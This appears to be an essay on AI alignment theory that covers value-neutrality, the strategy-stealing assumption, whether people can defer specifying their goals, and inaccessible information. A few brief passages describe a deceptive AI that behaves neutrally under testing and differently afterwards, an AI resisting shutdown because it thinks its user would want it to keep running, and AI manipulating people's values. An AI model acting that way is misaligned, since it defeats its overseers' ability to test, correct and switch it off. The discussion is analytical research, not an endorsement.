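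Coordination is a partial exception. A value-neutral AI could narrow the gap by helping people design fair institutions and keep them honest, even if those people don't yet know what they want. Agents with explicit goals would get the same help but need it less. An AI that was good only at measurable tasks would widen the gap. It could run the pooled factories very efficiently and still be poor at designing a board that its members could trust for fifty years, because nobody can check that kind of work until the board has been tested.

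## Whether one AI is equally good at every goal

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger examined how an AI might serve some goals much better than others. He called this a strategy-stealing problem, which confused readers because Christiano had used the term for whether your AI can match the strategies of the other agents in the world. After Wei Dai pointed out the confusion, Hubinger said he had been going back and forth between Christiano's idea and another one. He mostly wanted to know whether some values would gain an advantage over others if people made many copies of a single AI and put them to work for many different values. If none would, the AI is value-neutral.

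Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, did not see why the strategy-stealing assumption mattered. He argued that the assumption is false if developers fail to align AI, and that if they succeed, presumably nobody will deploy unaligned AI for aligned AI to compete with. Hubinger replied that he had a different scenario in mind, in which AI tries to do what its users want but is better at achieving some of their goals than others, so resources shift away from the mix of things people value.

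The two ideas coincide if nearly everybody uses the same AI. Your rivals then have copies of your system, and you can match their strategies only if it works as well for your goals as for theirs. Hubinger expects roughly this situation with early advanced AI. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so most organizations will find it cheaper to buy or license a copy than to train one, and those that build their own will probably follow a design that has already worked. One commenter agreed that the designs would be alike but expected the later training, which fits a system to a particular job, to vary a lot. A bank and a hospital might then start with the same model but end up with assistants that have different strengths.

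If AI systems differ, value-neutrality and Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption can each hold without the other. A value-neutral AI might be equally mediocre at everything, and a group that relied on it would fall behind anyone with a better one. Or an AI might be very good at gaining flexible influence and bad at most other things. Its users could match any rival's strategy, so Christiano's assumption would hold for them, but they would get little help using that influence. One of Hubinger's readers mentioned avoiding shutdown as a further case. It helps an AI with almost any goal, so it barely favours one goal over another, but it could still change how much of the world's resources each agent controls.

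Lukas Finnveden connected the two ideas in *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment that sorts nine of the eleven failures on Christiano's list. He grouped several because they make it easier to gain flexible influence in pursuit of some goals than others. For example, it is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check. So an AI that isn't value-neutral can make the strategy-stealing assumption fail, though this failure has no obvious place on Christiano's list. The nearest item is a failure to align AI, but an AI can arguably be aligned without being value-neutral.

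### Comparing gains

Hubinger's test for value-neutrality begins with some distribution of resources across a set of goals. Everyone then gets the same AI to help with their goal. If the distribution stays as it was, the AI is value-neutral. To measure how far an AI falls short of this, Hubinger proposed the formula

neutrality(f, Y) = stdev { V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) : y ∈ Y }

in which

- Y is the set of goals, and y is any one of them;
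- f is the AI's optimization procedure, which takes a goal y and returns a policy f(y), meaning a rule for what to do in every situation;
- V_y(f(y)) is how much value the policy can expect to produce in the future, as goal y measures value, with later value counting for less;
- no-op is the policy of doing nothing, so V_y(no-op) is how much value goal y can expect without the AI's help;
- stdev is the standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average.

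The subtraction gives each goal's gain from the AI, and the standard deviation measures how unequal the gains are. If three goals gain 5 each, the result is 0 and the AI is perfectly neutral. If two goals gain 9 and 1, the average is 5 and each gain is 4 away from it, so the result is 4. Despite the formula's name, a higher number means a less neutral AI.

Hubinger adapted the formula from attainable utility preservation, a method by Alex Turner and colleagues for discouraging an AI from actions with large side effects. Their formula averages the size of an action's effects on many goals, ignoring whether they are good or bad. Hubinger's formula originally ignored this too, so an AI that raised one goal by 3 and lowered another by 3 would have counted as perfectly neutral. Turner pointed out the mistake and Hubinger corrected it.

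The formula applies to a procedure that takes the goal as an input. One reader described a maze with two one-way doors, each leading to a different half of the possible destinations. Any fixed route through a door favours half of the destinations. But a procedure that picks the door based on where you want to go can help everyone equally, so a value-neutral AI doesn't have to limit itself to harmless actions that suit everybody.

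The gains have to be in comparable units, which means deciding how much extra profit counts as much as a given improvement in people's lives. The units also have to account for discounting. At 5% a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for less than a tenth of the same benefit today, so without an adjustment, an AI that served a short-term and a long-term goal equally well would look biased. Hubinger described the formula as a starting point. It requires a list of all the values people care about and an estimate of how the AI will perform in situations that nobody can sample before deploying it. He listed removing these requirements and running experiments as future work.

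Another reader noticed that goals no AI can advance would distort the result. Suppose the set contains the number of paperclips and the number of perpetual motion machines. An AI that achieves a gain of 10 for paperclips gets a score of 5, since the gain for perpetual motion machines is always 0. The only way to make it more neutral is to make it worse at producing paperclips. The reader thought rescaling might solve this but wasn't sure how. The same difficulty could arise with more serious goals. If an AI does nothing to improve the world a thousand years from now, it may be bad at this kind of work, or the work may be impossible for anyone.

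### Counting bits

In December 2020 Hubinger proposed another version, which allows for some goals being harder than others. It uses the definition of optimization power from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*. You rank all possible outcomes by how well they satisfy a goal, then find the fraction that are at least as good as the one the AI achieved. The smaller the fraction, the more powerful the AI. Yudkowsky expresses the fraction in bits, where each bit halves it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which someone achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4, or 2 bits.

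Hubinger ranks actions instead of outcomes, and measures the power of a whole model by comparing it with an imaginary system called a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by how well they serve a goal and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth, which is roughly like drawing ten actions at random and taking the best of them. A smaller *q* makes it more selective. To measure a model M's power at pursuing a goal U, you find the quantilizer that does as well as M and take its fraction, q*:

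opt_U(M) = −log₂ q*

Hubinger defines q* as the smallest fraction whose quantilizer does at least as well as the model. This is a small slip in wording, and the definition should use the largest such fraction. Any more selective quantilizer also does at least as well, so the smallest fraction could shrink towards zero.

A training procedure takes a goal U and returns a model, train(U). Hubinger calls the procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if

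stdev { opt_U(train(U)) : U ∈ Y }

is small, so that it produces about equally powerful models for every goal in Y.

Suppose a company trains one model to make a profit and another to improve the long-run state of the world. The profit model does as well as a quantilizer that picks from the top 1/1024 of actions, which is 10 bits because 1024 is 2^10. The other model only matches a quantilizer that picks from the top 1/16, which is 4 bits. The average is 7 bits and each model is 3 bits away from it, so the standard deviation is 3 bits. In effect, the company gets the best of about a thousand plans for making a profit, but only the best of about sixteen for improving the world.

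This version doesn't require anyone to convert profit and human welfare into the same units, and a goal doesn't count as neglected just because it is hard. An AI that picks a plan in the top 0.1% for reversing climate change gets as many bits as one that picks a plan in the top 0.1% for selling shoes, even if the climate plan achieves very little. But bits depend only on how a plan ranks, so they don't measure how much better it is than an ordinary one.

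The standard deviation also ignores how good the AI is overall. An AI with 4 bits for both profit and the world is perfectly neutral. If an upgrade gives it 10 bits for profit and 5 for the world, the standard deviation rises to 2.5, although the AI has improved at both. The result also depends on which goals are in the set. If one goal gets 10 bits and another gets 4, the standard deviation is 3. Adding eight more goals that resemble the first, with 10 bits each, lowers it to 1.8. Hubinger wants the set to contain the values that people might want their AI to pursue, and allows some to count for more than others, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

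Goals that many actions fully achieve are another problem. If half of all actions fully achieve a goal, even a perfect AI can score only 1 bit on it. Hubinger excludes such goals by requiring that a more selective quantilizer always does better. This also excludes the goal of building a perpetual motion machine, since every action is equally useless for it.

All of these numbers depend on how likely each action is before the AI selects one. Hubinger suggests a universal prior, which gives more weight to policies that a short computer program can describe, with each extra bit roughly halving the weight. A commenter pointed out that this would make complicated goals look better served than they are. Suppose developers have one planning program that works equally well for every goal, and they write each goal into its code. Profit might take 100 bits to describe, and a good society 1,000. The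 program for the good society would then be 900 bits longer and would seem to have about 900 more bits of optimization power, although the planner was the same. The extra bits could easily hide a real weakness at goals that are hard to specify. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for the length of the goal's description, which here would mean subtracting it.

A second reader doubted that a program with its goal written into the code should count as neutral, since its users can't simply give it a different goal. Another suggested considering how hard a system is to redirect. Suppose an assistant needs one sentence of instruction to pursue profit but a year of retraining to pursue public health. It might be equally good at both in the end, but most users would never pay for the retraining.

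### Checking an AI for neutrality

Hubinger hoped that demonstrating value-neutrality would help people supervise AI. A plan that an AI needs to stay competitive may be hard to justify to the AI's supervisor. If the AI could show that the plan relied only on value-neutral methods, the supervisor could approve it without the usual evaluation.

To make this possible, Hubinger wanted to split a model into an optimization procedure that would work for any goal and an objective that contains the particular goal. Researchers could then check separately that the procedure was neutral and that the objective was acceptable. Shah didn't expect the parts to separate cleanly, and wasn't sure that value-neutral optimization made sense apart from the AI's environment. Another reader suspected that a model built for one purpose would lack things that other purposes need. For instance, a model trained to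 find gold might learn a lot about rocks but nothing about people.

Hubinger conceded that some procedures work better for some values than for others but didn't think the problem was "that bad." As an example of a suitable procedure, he suggested predicting which action will produce the most value and then taking it. He contrasted this with training a new system by trial and error for each goal, which might favour simple proxies over what people really want. The predict-and-act rule treats all goals alike, but its results depend on the quality of the predictions. An AI that can forecast next quarter's sales but has little idea what makes a society flourish will do much better at increasing sales than at helping society flourish, even though it follows the same rule for both. To be value-neutral, it would need a good understanding of everything people care about as well as a neutral rule.

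A deceptive AI could also behave neutrally during the test and differently afterwards. Hubinger replied that the test should examine the model's internal algorithm rather than its output, but he accepted that an AI that plans ahead might still be able to cheat. He would therefore want some guarantee that the AI doesn't plan ahead in this way.

The 2020 version does not require taking a model apart, because researchers could train a model for each goal and compare how well the models perform. But they would have to know how good each model's actions were. A company can rank sales plans by trying them out. To find that a model gets 4 bits for the long-run state of the world, someone would have to rank possible actions by their effects on the distant future, which people find hard to do. The measure is therefore least usable for the goals that Hubinger worries about most.

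### When uneven ability does harm

Hubinger illustrates the danger with an AI aligned with Google's chief executive, meaning that it tries to do whatever he tells it to. He wants Google to make money, but he also wants other people to be happy, his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. The AI is much better at making money than at improving the world, because current training methods work best for goals that are easy to measure. He might give it a great deal of power and influence so that it can make money, either because he doesn't realize that his other values will lose out in the long run or because competition from companies with similar systems leaves him little choice.

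The AI's uneven ability doesn't guarantee this outcome. If the AI is even slightly useful for improving the world, the executive could end up with more of everything he wants. The result depends partly on how he divides his resources, which a simple economic model with invented numbers can illustrate.

A principal has one unit of resources to divide between a short-term good, S, and a long-term good, L. Without AI, each unit of resources produces one unit of either good. The principal gives both goods equal weight and values the result at

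(½Sʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Economists call σ the elasticity of substitution. It measures how readily the principal will accept more of one good in place of the other, and in this model it stays constant however much of each they have. A high elasticity suits goods like tea and coffee, where plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. A low elasticity suits goods like cars and fuel. (At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and the value is the square root of S times L.)

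Without AI, the principal puts half of the resources into each good and gets 0.50 of both. The AI then multiplies productivity by 10 for the short-term good and by 2 for the long-term one. The principal's best division of resources gives these results:

| Elasticity | Budget share of the long-term good | Short-term output | Long-term output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, any elasticity | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
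| 2 | 1/6 | 8.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | About 0.69 | 3.09 | 1.38 |

At an elasticity of 2, the principal moves so much of the budget into the short-term good that long-term output falls by a third, even though the AI has doubled the long-term output from each unit of resources. At an elasticity of 0.5, the principal moves resources into the long-term good instead, because short-term goods are now so plentiful that more of them would add little, and long-term output almost triples. The AI's relative advantage at producing short-term goods is the same in both cases, but long-term output falls only if the elasticity is above about 1.7.

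Even when long-term output falls, the principal has chosen that trade-off and is better off by their own standards. At an elasticity of 2, the overall value of the result rises from 0.5 to 3.0. The fall therefore hurts the principal only if they divided the resources badly or rivals forced the division on them, though it may also hurt other people.

A principal who misjudges how well one good substitutes for another could lose most of the benefit of AI. Suppose the two goods are hard to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, but the principal divides the budget as if the elasticity were 2. The result is worth 0.64 to them, barely better than the 0.50 they had without AI, when they could have had 1.91. Someone who sees profit figures every morning but gets no comparable news about the state of the world could easily make this mistake. Hubinger's executive makes it when he fails to realize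 what he is losing on his other values.

If rivals force the principal to divide the budget a certain way, the budget no longer reflects what the principal prefers. The executive might want to spend 69% of Google's resources on improving the world but spend only 17%, because a company that spent more would lose its customers. His long-term aims would suffer even if his AI obeyed every instruction and he understood the consequences perfectly.

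An AI that serves some goals better than others can harm people even when no one makes a mistake or faces pressure from rivals. Suppose two people have equal influence, and one cares only about the short term and the other only about the long term. Each gets a copy of the same AI, which multiplies the first person's influence by 10 and the second's by 2. The second person now has twice as much influence as before, but their share of the total has fallen from a half to a sixth. That may be fine if they want to plant a forest on their own land, but it is bad for them if they want a say in a collective decision, where only relative influence counts. Future generations are in an even weaker position, since they can't choose how anyone divides today's resources.

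### Telling the AI to hold back

Shah asked why people couldn't tell an AI not to push too hard on the things it understands until it has worked out the rest. In the two-goal model, that instruction might be to keep spending half of the budget on each good, whichever one the AI makes cheaper. The principal would then get 5.00 of the short-term good, ten times as much as before, and 1.00 of the long-term good, twice as much as before. If the elasticity is 2, this is worth 2.62 to them, compared with 3.0 for the best division. If it is 0.5, the values are 1.67 and 1.91. In both cases they get about 87% of the best possible value. For someone who doesn't know how far money can make up for a worse future, losing the other 13% seems a small sacrifice for protection against misjudging it.

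Shah's suggestion is a good answer to the simplest version of Hubinger's worry. An intent-aligned AI would follow the instruction, and one that understood the risk might propose it. But Hubinger's example suggests two reasons why it might not be enough. First, the principal may not notice that anything is being neglected, and so not give the instruction, and an AI that understands little about the neglected goals may not notice either. Second, it is easier to check that half of the budget was spent as instructed than to check whether the money is doing any good, so a company could spend billions on a department for the long-term future that produced only reports.

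Competition is the other reason. If the short-term good is money, a principal who spends half of their budget on making money turns each unit of resources into 5, while a rival who cares only about money turns each unit into 10. If both start with the same amount and reinvest everything they make, the rival will be 32 times as rich as the principal after five rounds.

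## Whether goals that cannot yet be specified can wait

The rival who cares only about money gets ahead by reinvesting everything. Someone whose goal is hard to specify could do the same for a while, and decide how to use the proceeds once they know what they want. This deferral argument is the main reason to think that people with vague goals can compete with an AI that has a precise one. It has five premises:

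1. Most long-term plans begin by acquiring the same useful things, such as money, knowledge and security.
2. An AI can acquire them without knowing its principal's final goal.
3. The principal keeps control of them.
4. The principal later works out what they want.
5. Waiting costs little.

If all five hold, a vague goal is no handicap. Each can fall a little short, but the shortfalls multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 40% chance of choosing a good goal today and an 80% chance if they wait. Waiting also carries a 20% risk of losing control of the resources and reduces what they can achieve by a tenth. If a bad goal is worth nothing, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58% of the best outcome, compared with 40% for choosing today. If the risk of losing control is 50%, waiting is worth only 36%, and they would do better to choose now.

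### The costs of gathering resources

The first premise is close to Christiano's original assumption, and Taylor's green and blue solar panels are one exception to it. Wei Dai suggested another, in which an unaligned AI might gain resources by using up things that humans will turn out to need, and people who copied it would discover this too late. He then set the objection aside because Christiano had described his approach as an interim one, which Christiano expected people to replace within perhaps a thousand years, before they had drawn on most of the universe's resources. Replacing it by then would protect distant stars but do less for forests and fisheries, since a race for influence would begin with what is on Earth.

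The quickest way to gain resources might be cruel. Wei Dai raised the possibility that the most efficient AI systems would run huge numbers of subprograms that suffer, and humans would not want to copy such systems. A rival might build one on purpose so that nobody could copy it, though Christiano was unsure whether that was possible. Christiano described the aligned AI as gathering resources "without costs that the user would consider serious," so the AI has to know something about its principal's values from the start. The principal can decide later what the future should contain, but someone has to decide now whether running a given program is cruel, and that may be just as hard to specify.

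### Short-term preferences and long-term plans

Wei Dai and Christiano discussed the second premise at length in 2019. Christiano wanted to build corrigible AI, by which he meant roughly AI that helps people stay informed, correct its mistakes and remain in control. He had written that such an AI would serve its user's short-term preferences. Wei Dai asked how it could then keep up with an unaligned AI planning decades ahead with superhuman skill. The resources that matter may include reputations, strategic locations, and technologies that take many years to develop. If the user doesn't realize that a technology will be decisive in thirty years, they won't tell the AI to start work on it.

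To keep up, the user might have to hand every decision to the AI, as in Wei Dai's chess comparison. Wei Dai concluded that there was a "fundamental tension" between respecting a user's short-term preferences and succeeding in the long run.

Christiano replied that he had in mind requests broader than starting a car company, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want." Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower preferences. In one, the AI learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and does not try to pursue very different goals on the user's behalf. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was unintentionally equivocating between an AI that only books appointments, which is easy to defend as safe, and one that acquires flexible influence, which is easy to defend as competitive. Christiano needed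 a single AI that was both safe and competitive.

Christiano defended the narrow designs as components to use during training. He said the AI that people finally deployed would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement about resources would reflect all the knowledge in unaligned AI systems. He also said he used "short-term preferences" to mean preferences-on-reflection, and admitted that this was confusing.

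Another reader explained the idea with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. Its long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network outputs before any search, and its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it chooses after searching through many continuations. Both short-term preferences are about the next move, but only the preference-on-reflection takes into account how the game is likely to go.

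Issa Rice, who posts as riceissa, compiled the list of six senses of "short" and "long" to clear up this confusion. Here is the full list, with Christiano's answers:

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The near future | The distant future | Short |
| What the AI assesses | Its next action | An open-ended goal | Short |
| Reflection | What the person thinks now | What they would think after long reflection | Long |
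| Search | The AI misses important consequences | The AI finds them | Neither, since this is only about the AI's skill |
| Object of the wish | "Whatever the user wants", under that description | The particular things the user in fact wants | Either |
| Explanation | A person can understand the reasons for an action | A person can only evaluate them by a procedure, with help from AI | Neither |

One participant also objected that an AI serving preferences about the near future would offer people junk food, since they like the taste and refuse it only out of concern for their later health. Christiano replied that he meant preferences about what happens soon, which depend partly on its later effects. Someone who wants to be healthy at eighty prefers, in this sense, not to eat junk food today. Christiano therefore treated the first two senses as basically the same.

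Rice still expected friction, because people who reflect for a long time will disagree with their present selves about many things. Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that might resist when its user tries to switch it off, because it believes the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano answered that serving someone's preferences-on-reflection is different from being corrigible, and that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard.

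Christiano's clarification answers the original objection, because an AI that serves preferences-on-reflection can plan far ahead and gather resources whose value its user doesn't understand. But the AI must correctly predict what the user would approve of after thinking it over. Wei Dai pointed out that it could learn the wrong way to reflect, or start from a mistaken picture of the user's mind. Christiano agreed that people still had to get the AI to try to do the right thing, and said this was where they were most likely to fail. Neither explained how to train such an AI, and some of what it would need to report may be inaccessible information, which training cannot draw out.

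### Changing what the principal wants

Suppose an AI builds up resources to spend on whatever its principal wants. An enemy can get them without defeating the AI by changing what the principal wants, because the AI will then hand them over. Christiano thought people could defend themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but he expected many to refuse. He thought they would accept isolation from physical dangers more readily than isolation from one another. Isolation from other people would also undermine the purpose of waiting, because people work out what they want partly by talking to each other.

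Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagined that it might be easier to convince people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to do something subtler. Anyone with the simple ideology could gain influence by recruiting, and people with more complicated values couldn't copy this strategy. Christiano thought this mattered more than attacks on a single principal, because it could happen before anyone had powerful AI. He endorsed some kinds of argument and deliberation. But if a computer found an argument by brute-force search that converted someone to maximizing complexity, he would not conclude that the conversion was fine.

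Wei Dai had explained in an earlier post why AI might make attack easier than defence. An AI can learn to manipulate someone by trying things and measuring whether the person now accepts the intended values or behaves more usefully. To protect someone, it has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that, so success at protection can't be measured. An AI that was best at serving measurable goals would therefore be better at changing other people's minds than at keeping its own principal's mind safe while they decide.

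An aligned AI could also corrupt its principal's values by accident. Image classifiers can fail badly on pictures unlike their training data, and Wei Dai saw no reason to think human values were any more robust. AI might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or invent entertainments much more addictive than video games. An AI sincerely trying to help its principal with a moral question might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

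Rohin Shah thought the comparison with classifiers was weaker than it seemed. People can reason explicitly and notice when they are in unfamiliar territory, and this ability has worked well in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. Wei Dai agreed that it often protects people from other people, but cited cults and Nazism as failures and doubted that it would withstand a much stronger persuader. Christiano accepted that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values, and described his remaining disagreement, about which problems deserve the most work, as mild. The three largely agreed that people are vulnerable, but none estimated how large an advantage persuaders would have.

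### Handing over to the next generation

Principals also die, and their successors may want something else. Christiano called this the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to carry them out, but one who believed that later generations would be wiser and should get what they wanted only had to wait and help prevent disasters.

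Christiano still worried about this roughly a tenth as much as about other ways values might change. His main reason combined common-sense morality and decision theory. Each generation's values exist because earlier generations gave way, and he might easily have been in the next generation's place, so he was inclined to give way to it. He also thought that people who consider themselves more right than their ancestors should accept that their descendants may be more right still. His other reason was that machines might make most decisions within sixty years, so each generation could choose whether to hand over to the next. He worried more about unfamiliar causes of change, such as genetic engineering that altered what people want.

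The philosopher William MacAskill treats the optional handover as a danger in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Death has always limited how long rulers and their values could last. If people can live indefinitely, or choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems they create, the values of whoever is in power at the time could last indefinitely. People might also learn to edit their own minds, and a religious zealot could then choose to be certain of a doctrine regardless of any later evidence. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new people who grow up without too much pressure to agree with their elders.

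This weakens Christiano's second reason not to worry. Technology that would let a principal preserve their values for a thousand years would also make it easier for them never to improve those values. A principal who defers specifying their goals needs to keep control and remain willing to change their mind, but most safeguards for keeping control make it somewhat harder to remain willing.

### Whether people would find the answer

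Even a principal who stays in control and keeps an open mind may not work out what they want. Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. The post lists five ways this might happen:

- people solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI;
- people come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI instead;
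- AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or from simulations of them;
- everyone agrees to halt technological progress before settling space, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking;
- corrigible AI systems keep their users safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until enough of them have worked out the answers.

The last of these is the deferral argument applied to a whole society. Shah was most optimistic about it. He thought people supervising AI would know their values might drift and tell the AI to guard against this. If some questions were dangerous even to think about, the AI could withhold them until it and its supervisors had a theory of how values become corrupted.

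Wei Dai doubted that so many people would be careful. AI companies compete for customers, so their products will tend to do what customers ask, including those with no interest in philosophy. If the companies' supervisors took charge instead, they would hold enormous power, which might corrupt them. Shah agreed this was a problem. The theory of corruption would itself be philosophy, and AI might not help much with it. Shah later removed his optimistic verdict from the newsletter he was writing because he didn't have good arguments for it.

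They also disagreed about whether AI would speed up technology more than philosophy. Wei Dai thought that people could safely push AI much harder in science, because scientists can test an AI's ideas with experiments and philosophy has no comparable check. Shah pointed out that there is plenty of philosophical writing to learn from, and expected AI to end up with much the same mixture of abilities as humans. In a later discussion, Wei Dai noted that AI could instead speed up philosophy more, since philosophical work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments, as scientific work may. But people would still have to tell real philosophical progress from convincing mistakes.

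A reader asked how much philosophy a pretty good future requires, as opposed to the best possible one. Wei Dai replied that people had a significant chance of getting lucky and doing well without solving the hardest problems, but thought it unwise to rely on this. MacAskill is also pessimistic about success by default. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, he argues that the best future is probably a very narrow target, which people would have to aim at deliberately and could easily miss. People who kept all their influence but never thought hard about how to use it would be unlikely to hit such a target.

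### How much time people need

In 2025 Wei Dai and MacAskill disagreed about how much a short delay would help. Wei Dai thought some of the problems, such as understanding consciousness well enough to know how to treat AI systems, probably couldn't be solved without a decades-long pause in AI development. MacAskill expected extra time to bring sharply diminishing returns. He thought that stretching a period of very rapid AI self-improvement from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be much easier.

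Wei Dai replied that the returns look different if people have to solve several problems and failing at any one of them would waste most of the future's value. One of Wei Dai's examples used the formula

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

If x is the length of a pause in years, the chance of solving a single problem starts at one half, and each extra decade halves the chance of failure. The chance of solving four such problems, if they are independent, is f(x) multiplied by itself four times over, or f(x)⁴:

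| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds only half as much as the first to the chance of success on one problem, but slightly more than the first to the chance of success on all four (27 percentage points against 25). Going from six months to a year adds about one point, but this figure assumes that people need a decade to halve the chance of failure. If AI did most of the thinking and could halve it in a few months, a short delay would help a lot, as MacAskill expects.

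A short delay might also lead to a longer one. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses "viatopia" for a society on track for a nearly ideal outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He imagines that the country leading in AI pauses for one month, and the decision-makers then realize they need another month, and then several more. No one has to agree in advance to wait for decades, and the decision-makers can get better advice from AI for each extension than they had for the one before.

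A commenter on the post pointed out that nothing guarantees the extensions, since the people involved may want different things by the end of the month. The same commenter worried about another of MacAskill's examples, in which a global convention has a month to write a constitution and could adopt a temporary one for a year. This might give people longer to deliberate, but it could also gradually fix the rules for longer and longer periods. Another commenter warned that people who want fast progress would see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one and oppose it from the beginning.

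### Choices that cannot be undone

Waiting to choose goals works only if the choice is still available later, and other people could take it away. MacAskill describes how a dominant government could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, make sure that every military and police robot obeyed it too, and keep copies of the AI in several places. If later versions seemed to drift from their original purpose, the government could reload the first version and consult it, which MacAskill compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

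A government could make its rule permanent without planning that far ahead. If it can secure its power for ten years, it might use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity," because each short period of control makes the next one easier to get. A principal who defers specifying its goals may therefore have to act well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

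Following Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, MacAskill defines a lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future. He guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. If so, most of the uncertainty will remain for later generations, which gives some support to waiting. But a third is a lot to settle in one lifetime, and people who have not decided what they want will have trouble influencing how it is settled.

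If everyone waited a few decades to settle space, they would lose little, because Christiano was right that such a delay hardly changes how much of the universe people can reach. But a group that waited while others launched could find that the others owned everything. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first may keep them, and MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy and to every other reachable galaxy.

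People could agree to wait together. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends delaying large claims on space, requiring international approval for them, and having major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison, with a limit of nineteen years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. However, Intelsat's members could all see who was keeping to the agreement, whereas probes that a rival launched early might be hard to detect and impossible to call back.

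Wei Dai gave a different reason why some decisions can't wait. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who learns that the other has thrown away the steering wheel has to swerve, and so should have thrown away their own wheel before finding out. Something similar could happen between distant civilizations that never communicate but can predict how each other will reason. If so, a civilization might weaken its position by thinking about the others before committing itself. The danger would then depend on how much thinking it had done, even if few years had passed, and a race for resources would involve an enormous amount of thinking.

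Finnveden replied that only certain kinds of thinking would do this. An AI that designs better cooling systems for computers learns nothing about how to bargain with other civilizations, so people could safely let it continue, but bargaining with other AI systems on Earth might teach it something relevant. He suggested making the competing AI refuse to bargain with other worlds and later replacing it with one that had learned nothing from the competition. The problem is speculative, and Finnveden's answer deals with most of it if people can keep the relevant knowledge separate.

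### Goods that cannot be stored

More ordinary losses are harder to avoid. A parent may not be able to say what a good childhood is, but the child will be grown up in eighteen years regardless. If the parent's AI spends those years making money, the parent cannot use the money afterwards to give the child a better childhood. If a species dies out while people debate the value of wild animals, a DNA sample could at best restore the animals without the habits that parents passed on to their young. If a country regains its political freedom after forty years without it, the recovery does not help the people who died before then.

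Flexible influence can preserve some of these goods if someone recognizes them in time. Most principals who are unsure of their goals could sensibly ask the AI to protect anything irreplaceable. But they can't keep everything. Land that stays wild can't also hold power stations, and a family that spends its evenings together has less time for work. To decide which losses are serious enough to prevent, the AI again needs some understanding of what its principal cares about.

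Deferral therefore suits goals for the distant future better than it suits many goals for the present. Someone who wants the next million years to go well can spend a century thinking first, if they can keep their options open. But a person trying to be a good parent has to act today, on whatever understanding they and their AI already have.

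## Whether plans can be judged before their results arrive

A parent can't wait eighteen years to learn whether an AI's advice was good, and an engineer can't wait ten thousand years to learn whether a nuclear waste repository leaks. They have to judge the plan from what they can observe now. The AI that proposed it may have a lot of information about how it will turn out, but this helps its users only if the AI reports it truthfully. In a 2020 essay, Christiano asked whether training can make an AI report truthfully when nobody can check its answers. He used the term "inaccessible information" for information that an AI has but that training can't get it to report.

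### Two ways to reach what a model knows

Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next. They can compare each prediction with her actual words and adjust the model when it is wrong. To predict her words well, the model may need a detailed picture of what she is thinking. The developers can train it to describe her thoughts, but they have nothing to compare those descriptions with, so they can't tell whether the model is right.

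In Christiano's definition, information is accessible if developers can get at it in one of two ways. They can check it directly, using other accessible information, and a single test during training is enough to count. Or they can rely on transfer, which means that the simplest model that gets the checkable questions right also gets a further question right. For instance, a model that learned to predict tomorrow by simulating physics might predict next year by running the same simulation for longer. Anything else the model knows is inaccessible. Christiano gave ten pairs of examples, including these:

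| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What Alice will say | What Alice is thinking |
| What a financial statement shows | How much money its owner really has |
| How senators will vote | The state of the alliances between them |
| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether a part has damage that is hard to see |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether it is correct |
| What will happen tomorrow | What will happen in a year |

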